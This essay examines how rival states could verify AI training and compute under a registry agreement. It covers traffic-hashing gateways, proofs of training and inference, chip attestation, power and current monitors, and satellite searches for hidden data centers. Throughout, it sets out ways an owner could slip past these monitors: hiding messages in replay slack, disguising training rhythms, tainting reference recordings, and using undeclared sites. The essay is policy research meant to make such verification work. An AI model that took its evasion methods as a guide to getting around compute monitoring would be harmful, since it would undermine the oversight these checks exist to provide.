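Snapshots require every chip to run firmware that both states trust. Cankaya and colleagues propose leaving the chips unchanged and recording all traffic in and out of the data center. A gateway on every cable to the outside world would hash the traffic and send the hashes to the verifier, while the owner would keep the data. If the verifier later challenged a hash, the owner would have to produce the data behind it and show that a declared job accounted for it.

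A dishonest owner would try to hide messages in anything the hashes don't cover. Some header fields in each packet can hold almost any number, so the gateway overwrites them with random numbers. Packet timing can also carry a message, so the gateway holds packets briefly and sends them on a fixed schedule.

The main novelty is that neither state has to trust a processor that the other made. Each side's device commits to a random number before either device reveals its number, and the gateway combines the two, so neither side controls the result. Passive optical splitters, which divide a beam of light without electronics, let each side watch the other's equipment. The owner gets a copy of everything sent to the verifier and can recompute the hashes to check that nothing else is leaving. In the same way, the verifier's equipment can confirm that the owner hasn't altered the hashes.

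For a registry, the gateway would mainly support the claim that a site did no undeclared work. A hidden run would produce a large file of weights, and the owner would have trouble explaining why that file was leaving the site. The gateway could also show that a developer had brought in another model or a large set of synthetic data, but not how much computation had gone into making either.

But the gateway doesn't monitor what happens inside the building. A state could train an undeclared model, keep it there and use it for research, sending out only short conclusions. An agreement meant to give early warning would then fail to do so. Cankaya and colleagues also plan taps on the connections between chips, which would record the training itself.

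They also calculate how much data could still leak. The facility has to allow for small differences when it replays a model's answers, and an owner could use that freedom to spell out a hidden message by choosing between nearly equal words. They put the remaining capacity at about 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, a site with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes that every chip is busy and the owner controls every answer, but it shows how much the size of the leak depends on how exactly the answers can be replayed.

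*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that checking finished models would reliably slow secret training if verifiers met any one of three conditions: using recomputation to cut hidden capacity below 0.01%, accounting for more than 95% of all computing, or wiping the chips' memory every few minutes. Its author knew of no prototype that met any of them. Cankaya and colleagues cite a test on a model with 30 billion weights that brought such a leak below 0.5%. If both figures measure the same thing, that result could still be fifty times too high.

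Nobody has built the gateway either. A software simulation handled 39 million bits a second, while a typical cable at the edge of a data center carries 100 billion. Other engineers have built equipment that scrubs traffic at full speed. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The design also depends on guards and inspectors to make sure no other cable or transmitter exists.

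### The facility where records are replayed

Hashes are useful only if someone can test the data behind them. The Oxford scheme would send encrypted data to a neutral data center. Cankaya's working paper for MIRI, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes that no confidential data leave the monitored facility, even encrypted. The developer would enter the challenged records into a sealed-off set of computers, and only an answer in an agreed format, such as whether the records matched, would come out.

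Those computers face the same problem of trust as the gateway. Cankaya would have several machines from different suppliers repeat the work, and would compare their results so that one compromised machine couldn't decide the outcome. AI chips would redo the computation, while much simpler devices would handle the hashing, the comparison and the release of the answer. Each side could examine or build these devices more easily than an AI chip.

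One of the possible rules the paper lists resembles a registry. Developers would report AI systems during and after training and submit hashes of every checkpoint. Cankaya doubts that totals alone are enough. A model's FLOP, or the share of computing spent on training, is weak evidence of what a developer did with that computing, so the system would capture evidence of each separate job. That is more than a notice-only registry needs, although the same evidence would also confirm the totals.

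A mismatch wouldn't prove that anyone had cheated. A cosmic ray can flip a bit in a chip's memory, and the checking software can misjudge an unusual case. If honest records fail one check in 10,000, 3,200 checks produce at least one false alarm 27% of the time. Investigators could rule out an error in the replay by repeating it, but an error in the original run would remain, and a cheat could claim that one had occurred. Cankaya proposes that the two sides test the system for typical faults beforehand and agree on steps of increasing disclosure that end in a finding of error or malice.

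The closest thing to a working check covers only finished models. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a May meeting organized by FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, reports that Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented a prototype that recomputes a model's answers and allows for small differences between runs. Participants named verifying training, including the amount of computing used, as a direction for future research.

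### Proving a training run without replaying it

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. To prove that a program produced a certain result, the prover turns the program's steps into a large set of equations and commits to all the intermediate values. The prover then answers random tests that a false calculation would almost certainly fail, and random masking keeps the answers from revealing the values. Checking the proof takes far less computing than running the program. With such proofs, the two states would not need a jointly trusted cluster with access to the developer's data.

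The obstacle has been the amount of computing required. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, Baker and colleagues estimated that proving a training run would multiply its computing by about 500,000 and would also reveal the model's design. The systems behind that estimate replace the rounded arithmetic of AI chips with exact arithmetic, so the calculation they prove also differs slightly from the one the chips performed.

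Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose to prove only small random pieces:

1. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of the model's design, its data and its starting weights.
2. During training, the chips hash some of the intermediate results at every step, while taps hash the traffic between servers.
3. An auditor picks a step at random. The developer reruns that step on its own chips and feeds the values into a proof program.
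4. The program produces a proof that the values match the earlier hashes and that randomly chosen pieces of the arithmetic are right.

The developer makes all the other hashes itself, so without the taps it could make up a consistent set for a run that never happened. The protocol would also let a developer prove claims during a run, such as "this run has used less than 10²⁶ FLOP". Those proofs would support the compute total in a registry entry, and the hashes would support the fields for data and weights.

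They estimate that the developer would spend 2% to 10% more on a $100 million run, mostly on making the chips repeat their results exactly. They leave out the cost of generating the proofs and assume that hashing will add only 0.5% to 1.5%, although one version they describe adds 1.6% to 3.3%. They think a proof of concept that others could deploy would take about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for specially designed chips.

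Despite its title, the paper offers a blueprint and thirteen open problems, and its figures for scale are targets, not measurements. It covers only the pretraining of dense models, which use all their weights for every token. It doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, runs spread over several data centers, or models that activate a small fraction of their weights at a time, as many leading models do. Even if the model in the three-stage example were dense, the proof would cover only two-thirds of its FLOP.

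### FlashProve

Proofs have come much further for inference, the running of a finished model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype by researchers at Anthropic, EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. The provider commits to a model's weights once and can then prove that those weights produced a given reply. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could let users detect a provider that had secretly substituted a cheaper model, and could help verify limits on the pace of AI development.

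Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports tests of FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights that uses about 17 billion of them for each token. The table compares FlashProve with the earlier systems that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe. The systems ran on different hardware, so the times are only a rough guide.

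| System | What it proves | Largest model | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML | One run of a finished model | 81 million weights | About an hour |
| zkLLM | One pass through a finished model | 13 billion | Under 15 minutes |
| VeriLoRA | One step of a limited form of further training | 13 billion | About 4 minutes |
| FlashProve | A reply to a request | 400 billion | About 9 seconds for 1,024 tokens |

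FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on one H100. Each token still takes about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested, so a provider that proved every reply would need dozens of times more chips.

Sampling again keeps the computation small. One H100 could prove 3,200 randomly chosen replies of 1,024 tokens each in about eight hours, and an ordinary processor could check the proofs in about 15 hours, at 17 seconds each. If the provider had committed to all its replies beforehand and 0.1% of them came from a different model, the verifier would have a 96% chance of catching at least one. The verifier would not need a copy of the weights or a trusted cluster.

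The team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to confirm that the protocol accepts only true statements and keeps the weights secret. They don't guarantee that the published paper, the version checked in Lean and the running code all match, so someone has to compare them by hand, and a state would want its own experts to do that before relying on the proofs.

FlashProve could show that the model serving the public is the registered one, if the registry entry included a commitment to its weights. It could also support the claim that chips listed as serving customers were running a finished model. It can't show how that model was trained. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, notes that researchers increasingly favor checking inference first, and that checking whether training obeys a limit is arguably harder. Checking inference first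 makes sense for an agreement that pauses training, because every permitted job is then inference. A registry allows training, so it would need proofs of both training and inference.

Even a complete set of inference proofs would leave some computing time unexplained. A proof shows that a reply is genuine, but not how many chips produced it or what the provider's other chips were doing. A provider that found a faster way to serve its customers could still prove every reply while using the freed chips for an undeclared run.

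## Whether sensors and chips can report what a data center is doing

Even if a company proves how it generated every reply it sends to customers, it still hasn't accounted for its other chips. To learn what those are doing, a verifier can use reports from the chips themselves or sensors that inspectors attach from outside. The chips' reports can be more detailed, but the owner controls the chips, and a company in one of the rival states probably designed them. An outside sensor takes a much cruder measurement, such as electric current, but the verifier can build and guard it.

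### How attestation works

Attestation, a chip's signed statement about itself, relies on a pair of keys. Only the holder of the private key can produce a signature, but anyone with the public key can check it. The usual steps are:

1. The manufacturer fixes a private key in the chip and issues a certificate that ties the matching public key to a genuine chip.
2. When the chip starts, a small program that nobody can change computes a hash of the firmware and stores it where later software can't overwrite it.
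3. The verifier sends the chip a random number. The chip puts that number, the hash and its security settings into a report and signs it.
4. The verifier checks the certificate and the signature, confirms that the random number is the one it sent, and compares the hash with those of approved firmware.

The random number stops an owner from sending an old report again, and altered firmware would produce a different hash.

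Some leading AI chips can already use a cryptographic key to prove they are genuine. This is part of confidential computing, which encrypts customers' data so that the machine's owner can't read it. Inspectors could use the same check to catch replica servers that carry serial numbers transferred from real ones, like those in the alleged smuggling case, because a replica has no genuine key.

A registry would also need a record of how long each chip worked and on what. Current chips don't keep a tamper-proof log of this, and someone who controls the machine can reset their counters. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, write that there is not yet any monitoring firmware whose integrity a chip could attest. Such firmware would have to count each chip's work, store the count where the owner couldn't change it, and link the reports from thousands of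 chips to one run.

With such firmware, the chip-hours in a registry entry would no longer depend on the owner's records. The verifier could add up the signed totals and treat any chip that failed to report as busy the whole time. An owner who disconnected 1,000 chips for 30 days would then have 720,000 chip-hours to explain.

### Finding a chip by signal delay

A signed answer can also show roughly where a chip is. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 km in a millisecond. If a server sends a chip a random number and receives the signed answer one millisecond later, the chip is at most about 100 km away, because the signal had to travel both ways. A cautious verifier would allow 150 km, since radio signals travel faster through air than light does through fiber.

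Extra delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never closer. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within five milliseconds must be within 750 km of it, so it can't be in Hong Kong, about 2,600 km away. This assumes that the key is still inside the chip.

Measuring network delay is better at detecting a chip's move across a border than a move between buildings. Moving a chip 50 km adds about half a millisecond to the round trip, which ordinary variation in network traffic can hide. A state could therefore divert chips to an undeclared building in the same region without changing their estimated location much. If it disconnected them, the verifier would know only that they had stopped responding.

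The United States may soon require location checks for advanced chips before export. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would give the Commerce Department 180 days after it becomes law to impose this requirement, according to Legis1. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 in March 2026, as WTFVote's *Chip Security Act* records. As drafted, the bill would allow location to be checked through inspections, company statements or signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

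Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) relays an MIT Technology Review interview with Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill. Foster said Nvidia representatives had told him privately that the company could implement chip tracking, though they "never put anything in writing". Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm his account. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Software that runs on the owner's machines would not be enough for a rival state, because the owner could remove it or feed it false data.

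Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reports that Congress was still considering location trackers for some chips on 3 December 2026. Supporters hoped to attach the measure to the annual defense bill, which the president was likely to sign. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the pending chip measures would pass at up to 65%.

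The law would only partly help a registry. It covers chips that leave the United States, so it would not show where the chips in American data centers are, and it would not apply to Huawei's chips. It also serves the American government, so China would need its own way to check the answers.

### A second processor beside the chip

A more ambitious proposal is to add hardware solely to check the AI chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each chip in an enclosure with a small "guarantee processor". All data and instructions entering or leaving the chip would pass through this processor, which could record what the chip did and sign claims about it.

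The guarantee processors in a data center could exchange signed messages and combine their records into one statement, for example that a run had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. The verifier would not learn the exact total or anything about the model. The processors could also enforce rules, such as refusing to run a large job without a license, but a registry that requires only notice does not need this.

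If someone tried to open the enclosure, a detection system would wipe the chip's secrets, including the signing key. The chip could then no longer produce valid reports. In a stricter version, the system would also burn out microscopic fuses and disable the chip permanently.

Petrie and colleagues are confident that engineers could build some version of this, though it might take several years and early versions might have to compromise on security. They suggest starting with existing equipment. A custom network card could act as the guarantee processor for a whole server, with locks, seals and cameras in place of the special enclosure. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) also considers retrofitting chips or changing only their firmware. A registry would need one of these options, because chips already in use would otherwise stay outside the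 system for years.

Ansari compares the guarantee processor with a design by Petrie that spreads thousands of tiny security blocks across the chip. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of an H100's total. An attacker would have to defeat many of them, but no single enclosure could protect them all. The guarantee processor is easier to enclose, but if an attacker defeats it, the whole check fails. Nobody has published how much the guarantee processor would slow the chip. Of the 20 hardware mechanisms Ansari reviews, those a treaty most needs are the least mature.

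Physical access is the hardest problem. People with such access have already defeated protections in current processors, including some that support attestation. A state that owns a data center would have time, laboratories and plenty of spare chips to practice on.

Ansari therefore argues that the hardware only has to make tampering evident, which is the standard the IAEA applies to its seals. Inspectors could then check a random sample of chips for damage. If an owner had opened 6,000 of the 100,000 enclosures at a site, a sample of 50 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one opened enclosure. Sampling would not detect an attack that left no trace, or an owner who used a software flaw to falsify reports on every chip at once.

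### Trusting a rival's design

Attestation also requires trust in the manufacturer, which a rival state may not have. Nvidia issues the certificates for its own chips. If the American government secretly ordered it to certify keys held by ordinary computers, those computers could send Chinese inspectors reports that passed every check but described chips that didn't exist. American inspectors would have the same problem with Huawei's chips.

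A country that uses foreign chips also worries that the designer may have included a hidden way to copy data or switch the chips off. Nvidia says it wants "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware", according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*. That paper supports the bill and points out that it does not require a kill switch. This is unlikely to reassure a foreign buyer, because an intelligence agency could arrange for a hidden function without a law requiring one.

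Petrie and colleagues would make the guarantee processor's design public and have experts from both sides question every choice in it. Inspectors would take finished components at random and destroy them to check that they matched the design. Both sides would also watch the factories. Until that was possible, states might accept a commercial version as a stopgap, with inspections and spying as a backup.

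Firmware updates are another source of distrust. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a guarantee processor could block its chip unless it installed new firmware regularly, perhaps every three months. If several states had to sign each update, any of them might be able to shut down another's data centers by refusing to sign. A system that only reports would avoid this risk, so it seems the better choice for a registry.

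All these schemes also depend on the cryptography behind the signatures. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, announced that each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement did not name the algorithms, but said the weaknesses don't affect the newer American standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers.

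Registry records may have to remain convincing for many years. If someone breaks a signature method in 2030, they could forge a report that appears to date from 2027. A verifier that stored the real report in 2027 would still have its copy, but it might struggle to persuade other countries which version was genuine. A key fixed in silicon is also much harder to replace than software. A new system should therefore use the newer standards from the start.

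### What a power meter can measure

A verifier that doesn't trust the chips can put a meter on their power cable. Every operation uses energy, so the total energy limits how much work the chips could have done. The limit is loose, because the owner can change the energy per operation by choosing a different number format or voltage.

Suppose a declared job has 100 operations, each of which could legitimately use between 0.8 and 1 unit of energy. If the owner runs them at 0.8 units each, the job uses 80 units, but a meter reading of up to 100 would still be consistent with the declaration. Hidden operations in a format that uses less energy might need only 0.4 units each, so the owner could add 50 of them and stay within that limit.

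Kimpson and colleagues measured the real ranges on Nvidia's A100 chips. In the worst case, a meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the chip could do at full speed in the declared format. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use a faster format. When they tested a disguised schedule, the meter missed at least 41%.

The limit fell to 5.9% when the verifier could rerun the declared work under the same conditions and the owner accepted other restrictions. If the same fraction applied to a site with 100,000 H100s, about 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations a year would go unexplained, nearly enough for two runs at a threshold of 10²⁶. Even that result assumes the declared job ran, which the verifier would have to confirm separately.

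### Recognizing declared work by its current

Electricity use may reveal more about the type of work. A chip's current rises and falls in a different pattern when the chip is training a model, answering users or sitting idle. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe around a cable feeding one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current.

Earlier methods learned from examples of training and recognized it with 97% to 98% accuracy, but detection fell as low as 43% against one disguise they had not seen. Kimpson's software instead learned only the declared work, which was reading prompts, generating text and idling. It flagged any five-second window that looked different, so the verifier didn't have to guess how an owner might disguise training.

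The software flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained prohibited training, including training that Kimpson disguised in five ways. Kimpson then ran the software as a continuous monitor that raised an alarm when it flagged three of five consecutive windows. It caught all 188 complete episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds. The shortest episode lasted about five seconds.

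In 8.8 hours of declared work, the monitor raised one false alarm, which came during the 8.35 hours of idling. Kimpson tested only about 28 minutes of inference. The monitor raised no false alarms in that time, but the test was too short to rule out a rate as high as 6.3 an hour. The result for idling is stronger, and it would help confirm idle chip-hours, which are hard to verify from a company's logs.

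The method depends on the reference recording, which the verifier makes on the owner's chips. Kimpson tested what happens when the recording is wrong:

| Problem with the reference | What the monitor did | Would the verifier notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors left out idling entirely | Stayed in alarm for 99.97% of idle time | Yes |
| The owner ran training during the recording | Could miss hidden training and raise no alarm on declared work | No |

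When Kimpson added only 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm level, the monitor completely missed one kind of hidden training. It still flagged ordinary training, so a simple test with a known training job would not have revealed the problem. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recordings, make them on several days, and test the monitor with work that closely resembles what an owner might hide.

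An alarm means only that the chip is doing something undeclared. Ordinary scientific calculations set off the monitor almost continuously, and any legitimate job that the owner forgot to declare would also set it off. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which leads to questions before anyone alleges a violation.

The experiment covered one chip and a model with 168 million weights, thousands of times smaller than a frontier model. It also didn't test disguises adapted to the monitor, which a determined state would use.

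### Alarms from 100,000 chips

One false alarm every 8.8 hours is tolerable for a single chip. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, more than inspectors could investigate.

They could instead count how many chips were in alarm at the same time. If each false alarm lasted ten seconds, about 30 of the 100,000 chips would be in alarm at any moment. A hidden run on 6,000 chips would keep thousands in alarm while it continued. Even if the true rate were 6.3 false alarms per chip per hour, only about 1,750 chips would be in alarm by mistake at any moment, so the hidden run would still stand out.

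That calculation assumes that false alarms happen independently, but a software update or a change in what customers ask for could affect every chip at once. Kimpson's method flagged 29% of genuine inference from other days when its reference came from a single recording session. If a change caused false alarms at that rate across a whole site, a real training run could be hidden among tens of thousands of them, or the owner could plausibly dismiss it as another false alarm.

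The verifier could also detect training with a single power meter for the whole site, a method that *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested in simulation. Chips that train a model together alternate between computing and exchanging updates about once a second, so their combined power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. The detection software follows this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, because averaging over even one second blurs the pattern.

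The software tests each five-minute window. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per window, an honest site would produce about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the windows into one verdict:

score of a window = 1 / (2√p)

Here p is roughly the share of honest windows that look at least as much like training as the window being scored. An ordinary window with a p of 50% scores 0.7, and one with a p of 1% scores 5. The verifier multiplies the scores and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. Five consecutive scores of 5 would be enough, since 5⁵ is 3,125. If honest windows are independent, the product has at most a 0.1% chance of passing 1,000 at an honest site, however long the verifier watches.

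The test caught most disguised training runs. Of eight ways to disguise the rhythm, only making the training steps extremely irregular worked well, and the test still caught 87% of those runs within a day. Most of the other 13% would probably have escaped however long the test continued. In a small experiment, this disguise required 93% more computing to train an equally good model. If that held at the frontier, a run that normally took 29 days on 100,000 H100s would take 56 days.

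These results come from simulated power data. Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate large batteries, which could smooth out the rhythm completely. A data center might install them for a legitimate reason, because power companies dislike large swings in demand. The verifier could respond by putting a meter between the batteries and the chips.

For a registry, the site meter is most useful where the owner declares only inference, because a site with a declared training run would show the rhythm of training anyway. To tell whether that rhythm came from one run or two, the verifier would need to know how much computing each had used, and power measurements are a poor guide to that. The verifier would have to look for a second run by other means, such as recomputation or the taps between chips that Cankaya and colleagues plan.

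## Whether undeclared data centers can be found

Meters, network taps and signed reports only cover the sites where they are used. A state could keep perfect accounts at every declared site and still train a secret model at an undeclared one. Until the 1990s the IAEA had much the same weakness, because its inspectors concentrated on material that states had declared.

### What Iraq and Syria left out

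Before the Gulf War of 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research center. After the war the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its nuclear program and gave the agency wider powers to inspect it. According to IAEA's *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991), Iraq replied on 18 April that it had nothing to declare, and nine days later it filed a list of nuclear materials and facilities. In late June Iraqi officials kept inspectors out of two sites and removed material from them, although the chief inspector had ordered that nothing be moved. Photographs suggested that the material came from a uranium enrichment program. On 7 July Iraq admitted to a large one that had explored four methods.

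Part of this program was at Tuwaitha itself, where buildings housed the research on two of the methods, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*. Iraq had also secretly produced and separated plutonium in facilities that were under IAEA safeguards. In an account published by PNNL, an American government laboratory, a member of the inspection team recalled an aerial picture of Tuwaitha that showed a huge area behind earth banks. A registry would have the same gap if inspectors at a large data center campus could enter only the declared halls.

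The same account describes a specialist who looked at photographs of another site, Tarmiya, and recognized the layout from Oak Ridge, where the United States had enriched uranium. The photographs were most useful to someone who knew what such a plant looked like. Iraq also tried to limit what photographs could show. The IAEA's 1997 report, reproduced by FAS, an American scientists' group, describes how Iraq stripped enrichment equipment out of Tuwaitha and Tarmiya and kept concealing parts of its centrifuge and weapons work even after high-level talks in 1993.

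Syria kept its secret longer. In September 2007 Israeli jets destroyed a building in the eastern province of Deir al-Zor, and by the end of October Syria had cleared and leveled the site. IAEA inspectors visited in June 2008. Syria told them the building had been for missiles and refused to let them return. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) concluded that the building was "very likely" a nuclear reactor that Syria should have declared.

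The agency had three main kinds of evidence. Images from before the clearing showed a building with the dimensions of a known North Korean reactor. The pumps at the river could have cooled a reactor of that size, and a pipe led from the building back to the water. Inspectors also found particles of processed uranium. Syria said they came from the Israeli missiles, but the agency thought this improbable because of the particles' shape and distribution. It added that absolute proof is impossible in such cases and that it must draw reasonable inferences.

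Confirmation took another fifteen years and a change of government. Syria's new authorities, who replaced President Assad in late 2024, gave the agency unrestricted access, and Arms Control Today (2025) reported that samples from a related site also contained uranium particles. In July 2026 the government told the agency about an undeclared site. *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (Liechtenstein, 2026) reports that inspectors had to tear down walls there to reach about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal. Most of it was reactor fuel. *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says* (Murphy, 2026) quotes Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, as saying the reactor had been "almost completed" when Israel bombed it.

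The IAEA didn't find the reactor while Syria was building it. Commercial satellites had photographed the area since 2001, but the agency examined the images closely only after other states had told it what to look for. The fuel stayed hidden for almost nineteen years, although the agency had good reason to think some existed.

For a registry, the most worrying difference is that uranium leaves particles behind, while computation leaves no comparable evidence. Inspectors found uranium particles nine months after the bombing, although Syria had already cleared the site. If a state emptied a secret data center before inspectors arrived, they would find a hall with an unusually large power supply and might be unable to establish what it had been used for.

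### What the IAEA changed

At the end of 1993 the IAEA began a program to improve its detection of undeclared material and activities. It could introduce some measures at once, including satellite images and environmental samples, because its existing agreements already allowed them. It needed new legal authority for others, so in May 1997 its board approved the Additional Protocol, which a state can accept alongside its main agreement.

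The protocol widens what a state has to declare, and it lets inspectors go to places the state hasn't declared. The Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* gives the notice periods. Most of the measures have a counterpart for AI:

| Additional Protocol | Nearest equivalent for a registry |
|---|---|
| Declarations cover the whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to waste, including research and exports of sensitive equipment | Declarations cover chip factories, memory makers, chip exports and data centers under construction |
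| Inspectors can go to any location the agency specifies with 24 hours' notice | The same right for any building that looks like a data center |
| During some inspections of a declared site, they can enter other parts of it with two hours' notice | The same right for every hall on a declared campus |
| Inspectors wipe surfaces and test the samples for traces of nuclear material | None |
| The agency draws a conclusion about the whole state | One balance of chips and chip-hours for the whole state |

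Inspectors who arrive two hours after calling could count a data center's chips and compare them with the inventory, because nobody can remove 10,000 chips from a building in that time. That many H100s usually means 1,250 servers. The inspectors are unlikely to catch an undeclared run in progress, because the owner can stop a job in seconds, so short notice would help in a different way than it does with uranium.

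The last row matters most for checking that a state's declaration is complete. Under the older agreements, the IAEA could be confident mainly about the material a state had declared. With the protocol, it also aims to give assurance about possible undeclared activities. According to the IAEA, the protocol was in force in 141 states by March 2023. Accepting it is voluntary, however, and Syria under Assad never did.

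### What satellites can reveal

A hidden data center has to get rid of heat. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that its cooling equipment looks like any other building's until the site reaches about 10 megawatts, which is roughly what 10,000 H100s need. At that size, a data center uses rows of cooling towers or large water chillers, although the building may cover only 2,000 square meters. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do, so such a small building with that much cooling equipment stands out.

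A site with 1,000 chips can use the kind of chiller found on hospitals and supermarkets, and one with 100 chips fits in a 12-meter shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

The 10-megawatt figure relies heavily on a test of one program that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to recognize data centers in satellite images. The program found every data center above 10 megawatts in the sample but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

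With only four small sites in the sample, a program that could find half of all small sites would still miss all four about 6% of the time. The sample also had nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the test doesn't show where in that range detection starts to fail. The program found every large site in the sample, but if there were 30, it could still miss almost one in ten large sites overall. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

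The table shows how long a site of each size would take to finish a run, at 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second for each chip:

| H100s at the site | Power | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP | If the owner doesn't hide it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 3 days | 29 days | Satellites reveal it |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 29 days | 290 days | Satellites usually reveal it |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 290 days | 8 years | Hard to tell from other commercial buildings |
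| 100 | 0.1 MW | 8 years | 79 years | No visible difference |

With a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, this looks fairly good for the verifier. A site too small for satellites to pick out would need most of a year, and a run that long is probably not worth finishing, because a competitor could start later with better chips and methods and still finish first. Rahman uses a formula for the longest run that makes sense:

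longest run in years = 1 / (growth in chip value + growth in training efficiency + growth in spending)

AI chips now do about 1.37 times as much computing per dollar each year, training becomes three times as efficient, and spending on the largest runs grows 3.5-fold. The natural logarithms of these yearly increases add up to 2.67, so the longest sensible run is 1/2.67 of a year, or about four and a half months. In that time 10,000 H100s complete 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than half the threshold.

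But a state needs only about 21,000 H100s to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in four and a half months. All the satellite figures are for sites whose owners aren't hiding them, and a determined state might build underground or disguise the building as something else. Koopmanschap and Barten think that hiding 100,000 chips would be difficult, but that verifiers could not rule out a concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000. A site with about 21,000 chips, which could break the agreement, falls within that range.

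Better chips make this worse, because satellites detect heat, while the agreement's threshold is measured in FLOP. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) estimates that a Google data center in Nebraska has 237 megawatts of computing equipment, equal to 199,000 H100s. By the third quarter of 2028, it should have 395 megawatts, equal to 904,000 H100s. At that ratio, a 10-megawatt site would match about 23,000 H100s and could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in around four months. Even if the threshold stayed the same, the smallest site that satellites can reliably detect would then be large enough to violate the agreement.

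### Power records, permits and purchases

Electricity records could reveal some data centers that look like ordinary buildings from above, because a data center's power use hardly changes at night, when most commercial buildings use less. Wasil and colleagues point out that economists have checked a government's claims against electricity use before, to question China's reported growth.

A steady 10-megawatt load is fairly common. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centers that size or larger at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, and it probably missed many in China. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. Smelters, paper mills and chemical plants also run day and night. Power records could therefore give a verifier a list of places to look at more closely, but only if the utility or a spy supplied the records. A site with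 its own generators might not appear in them.

Generators can leave other traces, such as permits. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI estimates the size of American sites from land-use maps, permits for gas turbines, and pictures of cooling equipment. xAI installed turbines across the state border in Mississippi to power Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

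This shows how much outsiders can learn about companies that have to apply for permits and like to announce their investments. It's weak evidence about a secret government project, which would do neither. Chinese analysts can read American planning documents much more easily than American analysts can find the Chinese equivalent.

Money is harder for either side to hide. At the prices Rahman uses, 10,000 H100s with their servers and network cost about $500 million. Epoch AI's estimate for Omaha, $9 billion for 199,000 H100-equivalents, implies about $450 million for the same number. American banks have to report suspicious transactions, and one report in the early 2010s uncovered an international bribery scheme and led the authorities to seize more than $100 million. Wasil and colleagues suggest that banks could also flag unusual purchases of AI hardware, which investigators could compare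 with customs records. That would work best when the chips cross a border, because a state that buys from its own chip maker through its own banks controls all the records.

Other kinds of intelligence are better for confirming a suspected site than for finding an unknown one. The heavy traffic between chips during training stays inside the building, so intercepting outside communications would reveal little. Sensors could pick up the vibration of cooling equipment, which may be the best way to detect an underground site, but someone would first have to place them nearby.

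### People who know about the site

A secret data center needs builders, electricians, technicians and researchers, and any of them could talk. The United States already pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their reports of securities fraud. In 2026 the Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would offer similar rewards to people who report illegal chip exports. A reward for reporting undeclared training runs would need no new hardware, so it could cover chips that companies have already installed.

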